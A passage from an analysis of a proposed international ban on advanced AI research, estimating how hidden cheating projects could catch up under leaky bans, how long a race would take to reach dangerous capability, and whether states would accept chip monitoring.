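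The reply is incomplete, because a ban changes what a small hidden project can achieve relative to everyone else. A project with a tenth of the field's effort would fall further behind each year in a race, but under a ban its rivals would make no progress. The size of its advantage depends on the leakage model and on where it started. If China is about a year behind, as AI Futures Project estimates, a Chinese project with 10 per cent of the field's former effort would take ten years to catch up if progress is proportional to effort, and a little over three years if progress scales with the square root of effort. An American project that cheated at the same rate would extend its existing lead.

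Those leads would matter to someone who mainly fears a rival, but someone who mainly fears superintelligence would care more about when anyone reaches a dangerous level. With a 100-fold margin and threefold progress a year, an unrestricted race would reach that level in about four years, compared with 13 or 42 years under the leaky bans above. Faster progress or an early breakthrough would shorten all these times.

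Honest countries could protect themselves by staying ready to resume research if the ban collapsed. MIRI's draft would let them keep their chips, so they could respond quickly if another country cheated. But any government could also use its chips to break out of the ban quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if everyone scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips under monitoring because existing AI services are useful, and they are optimistic that strong checks and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

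Daley doubts that every government would want such a bargain. Early warning appeals to a country that expects to fall behind, or that thinks any lead would be brief. A country that expected being first to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring, even if the monitoring worked.
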